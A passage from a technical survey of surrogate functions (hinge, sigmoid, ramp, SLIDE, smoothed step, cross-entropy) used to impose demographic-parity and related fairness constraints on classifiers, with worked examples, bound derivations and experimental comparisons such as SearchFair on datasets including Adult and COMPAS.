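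Flattening has a cost in optimization. In a linear model the average of a hinge is a convex function of the weights, but the gap subtracts one such average from another, and minus a convex function is concave. The difference can curve either way. Suppose the model has a single weight θ, group B has one member with feature 1, and group A has one member with feature 2. The hinge gap is

max(θ + 1, 0) − max(2θ + 1, 0).

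The gap equals 0 at θ = −1, 0.5 at θ = −0.5 and 0 at θ = 0. Limiting the gap to 0.1 would therefore allow θ = −1 and θ = 0 but exclude θ = −0.5, which lies halfway between them, so the set of permitted weights is not convex. The linear surrogate avoids this problem because it is both convex and concave.

The gap in averages of min(0, t) has the same difficulty. Zafar and colleagues call min(0, ·) convex when it is concave, but this does not matter because the constraint contains a difference of convex functions either way. They solve the problem with convex-concave programming, a heuristic that usually replaces the concave part with a linear approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats. The result can depend on the starting point, and they do not claim that it is the best possible trade-off.

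### A convex upper limit and a concave lower limit

Wu and colleagues avoid the subtraction by writing the true gap as B's acceptance rate plus A's rejection rate, minus 1. They apply the hinge to both rates, using f(x) for acceptance and −f(x) for rejection:

U = mean over B of max(f(x) + 1, 0) + mean over A of max(1 − f(x), 0) − 1.

Both averages now have a plus sign, so U is convex in the weights of a linear model. It is also never below the true gap, because the hinge is never below the step. To keep the gap from falling too far below zero, they use a concave function that is never above the step, min(t, 1):

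L = mean over B of min(f(x), 1) + mean over A of min(−f(x), 1) − 1.

Requiring U ≤ c₁ and −L ≤ c₂ gives two convex constraints. For the ten people, U is 2.6 and L is −1.4, and the true gap of 0.60 lies between them. However, any gap lies between −1 and 1, so these bounds don't narrow the range.

A theorem in the paper tightens these bounds. Let R be the largest gap that any classifier could have on the given features. The classifier with this gap accepts exactly those people whose probability of belonging to B, given their features, is at least B's share of the population. Wu and colleagues found R = 0.967 for men and women on Adult and 0.516 on Dutch, a census dataset with occupation as the label. If R is below a developer's limit τ, every classifier meets the limit and training needs no constraint. They produced such a case by shuffling the sex column of Adult, which reduced R to 0.046.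 Four standard classifiers trained on the shuffled data had gaps of 0.001 or less.

For the hinge, the theorem reduces to

L + (1 − R) ≤ true gap ≤ U − (1 − R).

The true gap is guaranteed to lie between −τ and τ if U and −L are both at most τ + (1 − R). Together, these conditions require U − L to be at most 2τ + 2(1 − R). But max(t + 1, 0) exceeds min(t, 1) by at least 1 at every score, so U − L is always at least 2. Both conditions can therefore hold only if τ ≥ R, when every classifier already keeps the true gap within τ. On Adult, no classifier can meet both conditions for any τ below 0.967.

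Lohaus and colleagues ran into this on their artificial data, where no solution existed for any symmetric limit up to 1.13, although a true gap can never exceed 1. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues tuned c₁ and c₂ by hand instead of using the values from the theorem. With tuned limits, their method reached smaller true gaps on Adult and Dutch than either of Zafar's methods. The two convex constraints are therefore useful for training, but a developer still has to count decisions to find the true gap.

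### Testing the relaxations

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* compares these surrogates with the true gap over a family of classifiers. Lohaus and colleagues drew 600 points in two dimensions, 300 from each group, with half of each group labelled positive. Each group's points came from two or three round clouds in different places, so the groups' distributions had different shapes. The classifiers were straight lines, and for each slope and intercept they calculated the true gap, the linear gap, the version based on min(0, t), and U and L. None of the surrogates was near zero for the same lines as the true gap, as a good surrogate would be. The linear gap did not depend on the intercept, and min(0, t) came closer but was still wrong for most lines that did not give everyone the same answer. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective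 Algorithm*, repeated the comparison for the linear gap and min(0, t) on similar data, with the same result.

In a second test, Lohaus and colleagues varied the complexity of the model. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult using a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a person by their similarity to training examples and can draw very irregular boundaries. They varied the limit on the linear gap and the strength of regularization. Tightening the limit reduced the true gap when regularization was strong but had no effect when it was weak. Their explanation is that a flexible model can change the scores of a few selected people by a large amount, which closes the linear gap with little loss of accuracy. The score of 8 in the ten-person example closes the linear gap in the same way.

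They then compared methods on six real datasets, with ten random splits of each. All the classifiers used the hinge loss in the objective and did not receive group membership as a feature. The linear constraint had a limit of zero. The table gives their test results for demographic parity with the RBF kernel, with the true gap followed by the error rate in each pair.

| Dataset | No constraint | Covariance constraint | Linear gap under that constraint | SearchFair | Error of a constant answer |
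|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Adult | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dutch | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.23 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.12 / 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.45 / 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 / 0.32 | 0.34 |
| German Credit | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.29 |

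On Adult, the constraint reduced the linear gap to 0.02 but left the true gap almost the same as without it. CelebA also shows the opposite failure. The classifier from SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, had a true gap of 0.01 but a linear gap of 0.38, so a tight limit on the linear gap would have ruled it out. On COMPAS, even the linear gap was 0.24 on test data, although training had aimed for zero. Lohaus and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

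The covariance constraint did better with plain linear models on several datasets. Its true gap was 0.03 on Dutch, with an error rate of 23%, about the same as SearchFair. On CelebA, however, the true gap with a linear model was 0.21.

### SearchFair

SearchFair minimizes

average loss + λ × R(f) + β × regularization,

where R(f) is now a convex surrogate for the signed gap. With λ = 0, the classifier usually favours one group. A large enough λ pushes it towards the other, and somewhere in between the true gap should pass through zero. The algorithm looks for that point by bisection:

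1. Train with λ = 0 and count the decisions. If the gap is positive, use U as the surrogate. If it is negative, use −L.
2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the gap now has the opposite sign. If it doesn't, try another range or another surrogate.
3. Train at the midpoint, count again, and keep the half of the range whose ends have gaps of opposite sign. The experiments repeat this step ten times.

The surrogate can be a poor approximation of the gap, because it only has to move the classifier's gap from one side of zero to the other. SearchFair uses the true count to choose which λ to keep. The proxy-Lagrangian method from Cotter's group also uses true counts, and it matched SearchFair's fairness on most of the six datasets.

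The guarantee requires the true gap to change continuously with λ. If it does, and the gap has opposite signs at two values of λ, it must be zero at some value between them. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under several conditions. The objective must be strongly convex, which squared-weight regularization ensures, so that each λ has exactly one best classifier. The surrogate must be bounded over the classifiers considered. Together, these two conditions ensure that when λ changes, the best classifier moves by at most a constant times the square root of the change. Each person's score must also vary continuously with the classifier. Finally, people whose score is exactly zero must make up a negligible share of each group, since a tiny change in the classifier could flip all their predictions at once. The remaining conditions are technical and hold for ordinary data.

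The condition on zero scores rules out the classifier whose weights are all zero. An appendix to the paper gives a way to check that this classifier is not the solution for any λ in the range. The other conditions on the classifier hold automatically for linear models with bounded features. Padh and colleagues object that the conditions are strong and that developers cannot build the method into an arbitrary model. For instance, a neural network trained in the usual way does not have a convex objective.

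The guarantee applies to the gap in the whole population, but the algorithm can measure the gap only in its sample, where it changes in jumps and may skip over zero. For equal opportunity on Communities and Crime, SearchFair with the RBF kernel had a gap of 0.30 on test data, no better than the covariance constraint's.

The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair's error rate is 24%, the same as rejecting everyone, and on Communities and Crime it is only two percentage points better than a constant answer. A separate theorem in the paper gives conditions under which a fair and accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't show that SearchFair will find it. The results on CelebA and Dutch are more impressive, because the method nearly closed the gap while keeping most of the accuracy.

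### The case for convex surrogates

Every local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one, and a strongly convex problem has only one solution. Two developers with the same data and settings will then get the same classifier from any starting point. Zafar and colleagues add that each solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other classifier of the same kind has both a lower loss and a smaller covariance. This result applies to the loss and covariance on the training data and does not carry over to accuracy and the true gap.

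The alternatives can be slow or unstable. Olfat and Aswani tried mixed-integer optimization and found it too slow for all but very small datasets. Lohaus and colleagues had to choose the length of training carefully to get stable results from Cotter and colleagues' non-convex method. Wu and colleagues found that their convex constraints gave a lower loss than Zafar's convex-concave method at the same true gap, and they suggest that the convex-concave solver stops at local optima. All of this applies to linear and kernel models. In a neural network, the score is not a linear function of the weights, so even a limit on average scores is not convex.

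The best results for a linear constraint come from Donini and colleagues. The table shows their linear models with group membership as a feature. Each pair gives the true gap in equal opportunity, then accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard model | Standard model, settings chosen for fairness | Linear constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.14 / 0.81 | 0.13 / 0.80 | 0.01 / 0.77 |
| COMPAS | 0.17 / 0.76 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.04 / 0.76 |
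| Drug | 0.44 / 0.81 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.05 / 0.79 |

An accuracy of 77% on Adult is only slightly above the 76% or so that a classifier would get by rejecting everyone, but with the RBF kernel the constraint kept 81% accuracy at the same gap of 0.01. These results look much better than those in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, where Donini's constraint left gaps of 0.11 and 0.17 on Adult under the same definition of fairness.

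The two papers use different features and choose settings, such as the strength of regularization, in different ways. Lohaus and colleagues pick the most accurate settings. Donini and colleagues shortlist all settings that reach at least 90% of the best accuracy, then pick the one with the smallest true gap in cross-validation. When Lohaus and colleagues tried that procedure, the linear constraints became as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though they still failed with linear models on CelebA. They argue that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the improvement. The middle column of the table partly answers this, since choosing settings for fairness without the constraint barely reduced the gap. On these datasets the linear constraint produced most of the reduction, and measuring the gap on real decisions during validation helped to avoid settings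 where the constraint fails.

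## Sigmoid, ramp and smoothed-step surrogates

A bounded surrogate stays between 0 and 1, so a single score of 8 cannot hide a gap as it did with the linear surrogate. One person in a group of five can shift the average by at most 0.20, the same as in a count. Very high scores are common enough for this to matter. Yao and colleagues found that more than 5% of people in Adult and COMPAS lay unusually far from the decision boundary, and that the classifier accepted nearly all of them. With a bounded surrogate, however, the constraint is no longer convex, and the developer must choose how steeply the surrogate rises at the threshold.

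### Formulas

The most familiar bounded surrogate is the sigmoid,

σ(αt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αt)),

where t is the score and α is the sharpness. It equals one half at the threshold and approaches 1 for high scores and 0 for low ones. At α = 1, the person in A with a score of 8 gets a value of 1.00 and the four with −1 get 0.27 each, for an average of 0.42. In B, the four accepted people get 0.82 and the rejected one gets 0.12, for an average of 0.68. The surrogate gap is therefore 0.26, less than half the true gap of 0.60. At α = 10, every value is within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is 0.60.

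Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, use a ramp, which is a straight line between two flat parts:

max(0, min(1, ½ + t)).

Replacing t with αt makes the ramp steeper, so that it rises only between −1/(2α) and 1/(2α).

*SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) moves the ramp to the right so that it starts rising at the threshold. For a score t, the function is 0 up to zero, t/τ between 0 and τ, and 1 above τ. It never exceeds the indicator, so a rejected person never counts as partly accepted. Padh and colleagues do the same with a curve, tanh(c × max(0, t)). More recently, *APFEx* (2025) also uses a scaled tanh and a clipped straight line in its fairness loss.

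Khatti and colleagues round off the corners of the ramp. They write it in terms of two functions of the form max(s, 0) and replace each with ½(s + √(s² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. With sharpness included, the smoothed step is

u = ½ × (αt + ½ + √((αt + ½)² + μ))
smoothed step = 1 − ½ × (1 − u + √((1 − u)² + μ)).

For people with very low scores this settles at about −μ/4 instead of zero, which is too small a difference to matter in practice.

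The table compares the five functions on the ten people, with α, τ and c all equal to 1 and μ = 0.01.

| Surrogate | Formula | Surrogate gap | Slope at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−αt)) | 0.26 | α/4 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, ½ + αt)) | 0.60 | α |
| SLIDE | max(0, min(1, t/τ)) | 0.60 | 1/τ just above zero |
| One-sided tanh | tanh(c × max(0, t)) | 0.52 | c just above zero |
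| Smoothed step | as above | 0.60 | about α |

The ramp and SLIDE give exactly the right gap here because all ten scores fall on their flat parts. For the same reason, their gradients are zero for all ten people, so training could not use either function to reduce the gap.

### A bound on the true gap

A bounded surrogate allows a guarantee that the linear surrogate does not. Suppose every accepted person has a surrogate value between 1 − γ and 1, and every rejected person has one between 0 and γ. Let r_A and r_B be the groups' true acceptance rates. Each accepted person in B adds at least 1 − γ to B's total, so

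B's surrogate rate ≥ (1 − γ) × r_B.

In A, each accepted person adds at most 1 and each rejected person adds at most γ, so

A's surrogate rate ≤ r_A + γ × (1 − r_A).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

surrogate gap ≥ (1 − γ) × (r_B − r_A) − γ.

If the surrogate gap is at most ε, then

true gap ≤ (ε + γ) / (1 − γ).

Swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction. With ε = 0.10, the true gap is at most 0.111 when γ = 0.01, but it could be as large as 0.467 when γ = 0.25.

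Khatti and colleagues print a slightly smaller bound, ε + γ, which can fail. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone in B with a surrogate value of 0.9 and rejects everyone in A with a value of 0.1. Then γ is 0.1 and the surrogate gap is 0.8, so the printed bound is 0.9, but the true gap is 1. The printed bound also fails for the ten people at α = 1, where the surrogate gap is 0.26 and γ is 0.27. Their sum is 0.53, below the true gap of 0.60. The corrected bound is 0.73.

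The mistake is in the step of the proof that rescales the surrogate φ to 2φ − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. Rescaling doubles every distance, so a value within γ of 1 is then only guaranteed to be within 2γ of it, but the proof still uses γ. Fixing this step gives ε + 2γ, which is correct but looser than (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) whenever ε + 2γ < 1. The error has little practical effect when γ is small. With ε = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the printed bound is 0.110, while (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) is 0.111.

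Yao and colleagues give the formula ε/2 + γ for the sigmoid σ(αt). This formula cannot be right for a surrogate that runs from 0 to 1, because a very sharp surrogate has almost the same gap as the true count. For the ten people at α = 10, the surrogate gap is 0.60 and γ is below 0.0001, so the formula gives 0.30, half the true gap. Their proof assumes that the surrogate passes through the origin and takes opposite values for opposite scores, which is true of 2σ(αt) − 1 but not of σ(αt). With 2σ(αt) − 1, an accepted and a rejected person differ by 2 instead of 1, so the surrogate gap doubles to 1.20 and the formula correctly gives 0.60.

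### People close to the threshold

These bounds require every person's surrogate value to be close to 0 or 1, which is demanding. For a sigmoid to be within 0.05 of 0 or 1, the score must be at least 2.94/α from the threshold, which is 2.94 at α = 1 and 0.29 at α = 10.

Yao and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, which allows k people to break the condition. It adds

½ × (1/N_A + 1/N_B) × k

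to the first, where N_A and N_B are the group sizes. The term reflects how wrong the surrogate can be about one person. Someone exactly at the threshold has a rescaled value of 0 when the correct value is 1 or −1. This is an error of 1 on the rescaled surrogate, or one half on the ordinary sigmoid, and it affects the average of a group in proportion to one over the group's size. The same term can be added to the corrected bound for the ordinary sigmoid, ε + 2γ.

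If 1% of people break the condition, the extra term is 0.02 for two groups of equal size, 0.023 for men and women in Adult, and 0.109 for the two age groups in Bank Marketing. Yao and colleagues conclude that balanced datasets help fairness, but their proof counts all k people who break the condition against both groups, although each person belongs to only one. If 1% of each group breaks the condition, the correct extra term is 0.01, however unequal the groups are. Imbalance weakens the guarantee only if the people who break the condition are concentrated in the smaller group.

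They also conclude that dealing with people far from the boundary would reduce k. This does not follow, because a sigmoid gives those people values very close to 0 or 1, which satisfy the condition. The k people are the ones near the threshold. More usefully, they conclude that a moderate α can be enough, since the bound tolerates a few exceptions.

Raising α reduces γ only if the scores stay fixed, and training changes them. Suppose a developer sets α = 10 and trains only an offset for group A, aiming for a surrogate gap of zero. B's surrogate rate is 0.80. A reaches the same rate at an offset of 1.11, which raises the scores of the four people at −1 to 0.11 and gives them surrogate values of 0.75. The surrogate gap is then zero, but the classifier accepts everyone in A and 80% of B, so the true gap is −0.20. A larger α does not help, because the matching offset is 1 + ln(3)/α. At α = 50,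 the four people have scores of 0.02 and the same surrogate values of 0.75. With a bounded surrogate, the surrogate gap can therefore be zero when the true gap is not, if scores cluster near the threshold.

Kim and colleagues measure this risk by the density of scores near the threshold. For SLIDE, they bound the approximation error by M × τ, where M is large if many scores are concentrated there. In the earlier normally distributed population, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, SLIDE with τ = 0.2 gives an acceptance rate of 27.5%, while the true rate is 30.9%. If SLIDE underestimated the other group's rate by the same amount, the two errors would cancel in the difference between the groups' rates.

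M depends on the trained classifier, so it is unknown before training. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating M × τ after training, by comparing SLIDE with a counterpart that rises just below the threshold instead of just above it. Their example rule is to discard the classifier if the estimate exceeds 10% of the classifier's measured unfairness. Their classifiers passed this check on all the datasets they analysed. Their proof that the true gap approaches the chosen limit in large samples is also meaningful only if M stays bounded.

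### Surrogate values as acceptance probabilities

Goh and colleagues offer another way to remove the approximation error. They change the decision rule so that the classifier accepts each person with a probability equal to the surrogate value. The surrogate rate is then exactly the expected acceptance rate, so limiting the surrogate gap also limits the expected gap.

With the offset of 1.11 and α = 10, such a classifier would accept each of A's four lower-scoring people with probability 0.75, so A's expected acceptance rate would be 80%, the same as B's. Randomized post-processing gave the same solution for the ten people. With α = 1 and no offset, each of the four people with a score of −1 would have a 27% chance of acceptance, and each person in B with a score of 1.5 would have an 18% chance of rejection.

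Goh and colleagues report that decisions at a fixed threshold seem to work better in practice than random decisions, despite the exact match that random decisions give on training data. In a test at Google on whether to show users an interface element, the fixed threshold gave significantly better results than random decisions from the same trained models. Using a fixed threshold, however, brings back the approximation error.

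### The cost of sharpness

The slope of the sigmoid at score t is α × σ(αt) × (1 − σ(αt)). Raising α makes the slope larger at the threshold but much smaller far from it.

| Sharpness α | Slope at score 0 | Slope at score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 12.5 | about 10⁻²⁰ |

The sigmoid's slope at a given distance from the threshold is largest when α is about 1.5 divided by that distance. For someone with a score of 1 or −1, that is α ≈ 1.5. Raising α further makes the count more accurate but weakens the gradient for changing that person's decision.

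At α = 50, the derivative of A's surrogate rate with respect to an offset is about 8 × 10⁻²¹, compared with 0.16 at α = 1. A multiplier would have to be about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as large to have the same effect. In single-precision arithmetic, σ(50) rounds to exactly 1, so a program that multiplies σ by 1 − σ gets a slope of exactly zero for a score of 1, which is as useless for training as the indicator's zero slope.

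The smoothed step has an advantage here because its slope shrinks only as the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, while the sigmoid's shrinks exponentially. With α = 50 and μ = 0.01, the smoothed step's slope at a score of 1 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is small but roughly 10¹⁵ times the sigmoid's.

Researchers disagree about how much a sharp surrogate hurts training. Yao and colleagues warn that a very large α makes training harder because the gradients shrink, and Padh and colleagues recommend small values of c for a similar reason. Khatti and colleagues, however, used α = 50 and did not find the problem harder to solve.

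The scale of the scores probably explains part of the disagreement. Khatti and colleagues subtract the threshold from a network output between 0 and 1, so their scores span a range of only 1. A sigmoid with α = 50 still has a slope of 0.33 at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold. Without scaling, their sigmoid would be nearly flat. If the threshold is 0.5, the scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and σ(t) between 0.38 and 0.62. One group's surrogate rate is then always at least 61% of the other's, so a requirement of 60% would have no effect, even on a classifier that accepted everyone in one group and no one in the other. This fits their finding that the unscaled sigmoid fell far short of the required ratio, while α = 50 matched it closely.

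A value of α therefore means little unless the spread of the scores is also given. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect on the surrogate as multiplying α by 10, and a model can undo a large α by shrinking its weights. If the ten people's scores are divided by 100, a sigmoid with α = 10 gives a surrogate gap of only 0.002, although all ten decisions are unchanged. Near zero, σ(αt) is almost the straight line ½ + αt/4, so the surrogate hides the gap in the same way the linear one does. The bound does reflect the problem, since γ is 0.475 for the shrunken scores and the true gap could therefore be as large as 0.91.

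### Sharpness as the width of a window

When an offset shifts every score in a group of n people equally, the derivative of the group's surrogate rate is

(1/n) × sum over the group of α × σ′(αf(x)).

The function σ′ is a bell-shaped curve with an area of 1, so the formula is a kernel density estimate. It estimates the density of scores at the threshold by counting nearby scores more heavily than distant ones. Its bandwidth, which sets the width of the bell, is 1/α. For other model weights, each term is also multiplied by ∂f(x)/∂θ, and the result estimates the derivative in Fries's formula.

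Choosing α is thus the same problem as choosing a window width. In the normally distributed population, the true density at the threshold is 0.352. The table shows what the averaged slope would be in batches of 100 people.

| Sharpness α | Average estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

At α = 1, the estimate hardly varies from batch to batch but is 43% too low. At α = 1,000, it is right on average, but its typical error is more than twice the quantity it estimates, because most batches contain nobody close enough to the threshold to affect the gradient and an occasional batch gives a huge one.

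By the usual approximation for kernel estimates, the total gradient error in this example is smallest at an α of about 4 for batches of 100 and about 10 for a sample of 10,000. The α that minimises this error grows only with the fifth root of the sample size, so it is about 2.5 times as large for a sample 100 times as large. The bound on the true gap improves with a larger α, so a developer may accept noisier gradients to bring the surrogate closer to the count.

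The ramp corresponds to a hard-edged window that gives equal weight to everyone within 1/(2α) of the threshold and no weight to anyone else. SLIDE's window covers only scores between 0 and τ, so it lies to one side of the threshold and introduces more bias. With τ = 0.2, it gives an average of 0.333 in this population, while a window of the same width centred on the threshold gives 0.352.

Kim and colleagues suggest a new fairness criterion, based on SLIDE's window, that compares groups only by the share of their members with scores between 0 and τ.

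Some methods estimate the score distribution directly. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) describes a version of its method that uses a kernel density estimate with a normal kernel of standard deviation 0.5. A sigmoid whose derivative has the same standard deviation would have α ≈ 3.6.

### Non-convexity and the ramp method

A limit on the gap in a bounded surrogate is not a convex constraint, even for a linear model. Take the one-weight model from the hinge example, with feature 1 for B's only member and feature 2 for A's. At α = 1 the sigmoid gap is σ(θ) − σ(2θ), which is 0 at θ = 0, −0.15 at θ = 1 and −0.007 at θ = 5. A limit of 0.10 on its absolute value allows θ = 0 and θ = 5 but excludes θ = 1 between them. The model accepts both people for every positive θ, so the true gap at θ = 1 is zero and the exclusion is unnecessary.

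Training can therefore stop at a local optimum, a risk that Wu, Zhang and Wu also note in *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018).

Goh and colleagues handle the ramp with a series of convex problems. They write each limit as a rate constraint, then apply a procedure called majorization-minimization:

1. Start from weights that satisfy the ramp constraints.
2. Replace each person's ramp with a convex function that is never below it and equals it at the person's current score. For acceptance, this is the hinge max(0, ½ + t) if the current score is at most ½, and the constant 1 if it is higher. For rejection, it is the mirror image.
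3. Solve the convex problem, update the scores and repeat from step 2.

Because the replacements are never below the ramp rates, every solution in step 3 satisfies the ramp constraints. The replacements are exact at the current solution, so that solution still satisfies the constraints and the objective can't get worse. For fixed multipliers, standard software can solve each convex problem, which amounts to training a support vector machine (a linear classifier with a hinge loss) with a different weight for each person.

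The starting point can determine whether the convex problem has a solution. In the ten-person example with ε = 0.10, B's acceptance rate plus A's rejection rate must be at most 1.10. If the procedure started from the current scores, it would replace the ramp with the constant 1 for the four accepted people in B and the four rejected people in A. The sum would then be at least 1.60 for any new weights, so the problem would have no solution. If all weights start at zero, everyone has a ramp value of one half and the sum is 1.00, which satisfies the limit.

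In their test on Adult, Goh and colleagues start from zero, so in the first round every person's term in the constraint is a hinge, much as in the convex upper bound that Wu and colleagues use. In later rounds, the term becomes a constant for people who have moved far enough past the threshold, and raising their scores further no longer affects the constraint. The final result still depends on the starting point, and Goh and colleagues say it will be suboptimal.

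Their test compared the ramp method with a support vector machine trained under the linear constraint. They limited the ratio of men's to women's acceptance rates and averaged the results over 100 runs. At any ratio on the test data, the ramp method was much more accurate, and it reached ratios the linear constraint could not reach at any setting. It was also easier to control, because the ratio the developer asked for was a good guide to the ratio on the test data.

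### Gradual sharpening

A developer can start with a small α and raise it during training to try to get the benefits of both small and large values. The ten-person example shows why this could work. Suppose again that the developer trains only an offset for group A and brings the surrogate gap to zero at each stage. The four people in A start at a score of −1.

| Stage | Score of the four people at the start | Slope for each of them | Score at the end |
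|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| α = 10 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| α = 50 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The slope is about 0.2 at the start of every stage, because each stage brings the four people closer to the threshold before the sigmoid gets narrower. Going directly from α = 1 to α = 50 would give a slope of about 10⁻⁷, and starting at α = 50 would give 10⁻²⁰, so the size of each increase matters as well as the final α. Sharpening gradually does not fix the cluster at the threshold, and the true gap is −0.20 at the end of all three stages.

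Kim and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They trained networks with SLIDE from several random sets of weights and kept the fairest result. They also trained with SLIDE starting from a solution found with the hinge surrogate, which they call HySLIDE. The table gives the gap in acceptance rates on test data, at similar accuracy.

| Dataset | SLIDE from random starts | SLIDE from a hinge solution |
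|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Law School | 0.008 | 0.014 |

Starting from the hinge solution did not help, though the differences are small and come from only three random splits of each dataset. HySLIDE also switches surrogates only once, so it does not test a gradual increase. Values of τ from 0.01 to 0.2 gave similar levels of fairness in these experiments, although the steepest ramp is 20 times as steep as the shallowest.

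## Cross-entropy as a stand-in for error and acceptance rates

Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy anyway, and it requires no choice of sharpness. Developers of fair classifiers substitute it for the whole population's error rate in the objective, for each group's error rate in group-loss constraints, and for the acceptance indicator inside a rate, where it is called log-sigmoid. A group-loss constraint either caps every group's average loss or limits the difference between the averages. A cap on a group's loss also caps its error rate, but a limit on the difference guarantees nothing about the groups' errors.

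### Caps on each group's loss

For a person with margin m, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It equals ln 2, about 0.693, at a margin of zero, and falls towards zero as the margin grows. Dividing it by ln 2 gives a function that is at least 1 for every wrong decision and above 0 for every right one:

zero-one loss ≤ ln(1 + e^(−m)) / ln 2.

| Margin m | Zero-one loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy ÷ ln 2 |
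|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.40 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The inequality holds for each person, so it also holds for a group's average. If a group's average cross-entropy is at most c, its error rate is at most c/ln 2. To guarantee an error rate of 10% or less, c can be at most about 0.069.

Few real problems allow such a low loss. Suppose every label in a group has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the features suggest. The best possible model gives each person's more likely label a probability of 0.9. It is wrong 10% of the time, but its average cross-entropy of 0.325 guarantees only an error rate of at most 47%. On Adult, good logistic regression models have a cross-entropy of about 0.35, which guarantees an error rate of at most 50%, about twice the error rate of rejecting everyone.

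*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) calls a set of such caps bounded group loss. For each group, its Lagrangian adds a multiplier times the amount by which the group's loss exceeds its cap. Because the objective and the constraints use the same loss, training with fixed multipliers is ordinary training with a larger weight on some groups. For example, a group that makes up 20% of the data and has a multiplier of 0.4 gets a weight of 1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3 per person. The weights are never negative, so the problem stays convex with a linear model and cross-entropy. But it may have no solution if the caps are too low for any available model to meet.

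*Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (2022) applies the caps to federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. It also proposes a conditional version with a separate cap for each label, which can limit the gaps in equalized odds. If cross-entropy among people with label +1 is at most c in both groups, each group's false negative rate lies between 0 and c/ln 2, so the true positive rates differ by at most c/ln 2. The same argument applies to false positive rates but not to demographic parity, because a model with almost no loss reproduces the labels, including any difference in how often each group has the label +1.

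### Limits on the difference between groups' losses

Two groups can have nearly the same average cross-entropy but different error rates. Suppose a classifier is right about all five members of one group, with a margin of 0.1 each time. Their average cross-entropy is 0.644. In another group of five, it is right about four people with a margin of 3 and wrong about one with a margin of −3, for an average of 0.649. The error rates are 0% in the first group and 20% in the second.

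Error rates can differ much more in larger groups. If a classifier is wrong about 99 people with a margin of −0.001 each and right about one person with a margin of 10, the average loss is 0.687. A group in which it is right about everyone with a margin of 0.013 has the same average loss. The error rates are 99% and 0%, so even when losses are exactly equal, error rates can differ by almost 100 percentage points.

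A limit on the difference in average cross-entropy between groups can also exclude classifiers with equal error rates. If every margin is 0.1 in one group and 3 in the other, the classifier makes no mistakes in either group, but the average losses are 0.644 and 0.049.

That exclusion may be what a developer wants. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 52% for the correct label, and a margin of 3 to 95%. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, argue that equal error rates depend only on the final decisions, while equal losses also depend on how well the model estimates probabilities. They give medical diagnosis and click prediction as settings where the probability itself matters. A doctor who reads a risk estimate of 52% learns much less than one who reads 95%, even if both estimates are on the correct side of the threshold. Khalili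 and colleagues do not claim that equal loss is a better definition of fairness than the others.

The constraint is harder to satisfy than a cap because, as with the hinge, the difference need not be convex. Their algorithm replaces it with a series of caps:

1. Find the best model for each group alone. The first group's losses under these two models give a lower and an upper end for its cap.
2. Set the cap halfway between the ends and minimize the second group's loss subject to it.
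3. If the second group's loss is at or above the cap, search the upper half of the range next. Otherwise, search the lower half.

Each step is a convex problem if the losses are convex in the weights. The search converges to the best model with equal losses for the two groups, provided that each group's loss is no higher than the other's under the model that fits it best. For a neural network, the algorithm adjusts only the last layer and leaves the others fixed.

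The experiment tested logistic regression on the Adult dataset, with White and Black people as the groups. The methods aim for equal loss across the two groups, and the table gives averages on test data over five random splits.

| Method | Overall cross-entropy | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Series of caps | 0.352 | 0.034 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| Penalty with a growing weight | 0.559 | 0.009 |
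| FairBatch, which changes how often each group is sampled | 1.572 | 0.619 |

The penalty method has the smallest difference, but its loss of 0.559 is about what a model would get by predicting a 24% probability of a high income for everyone.

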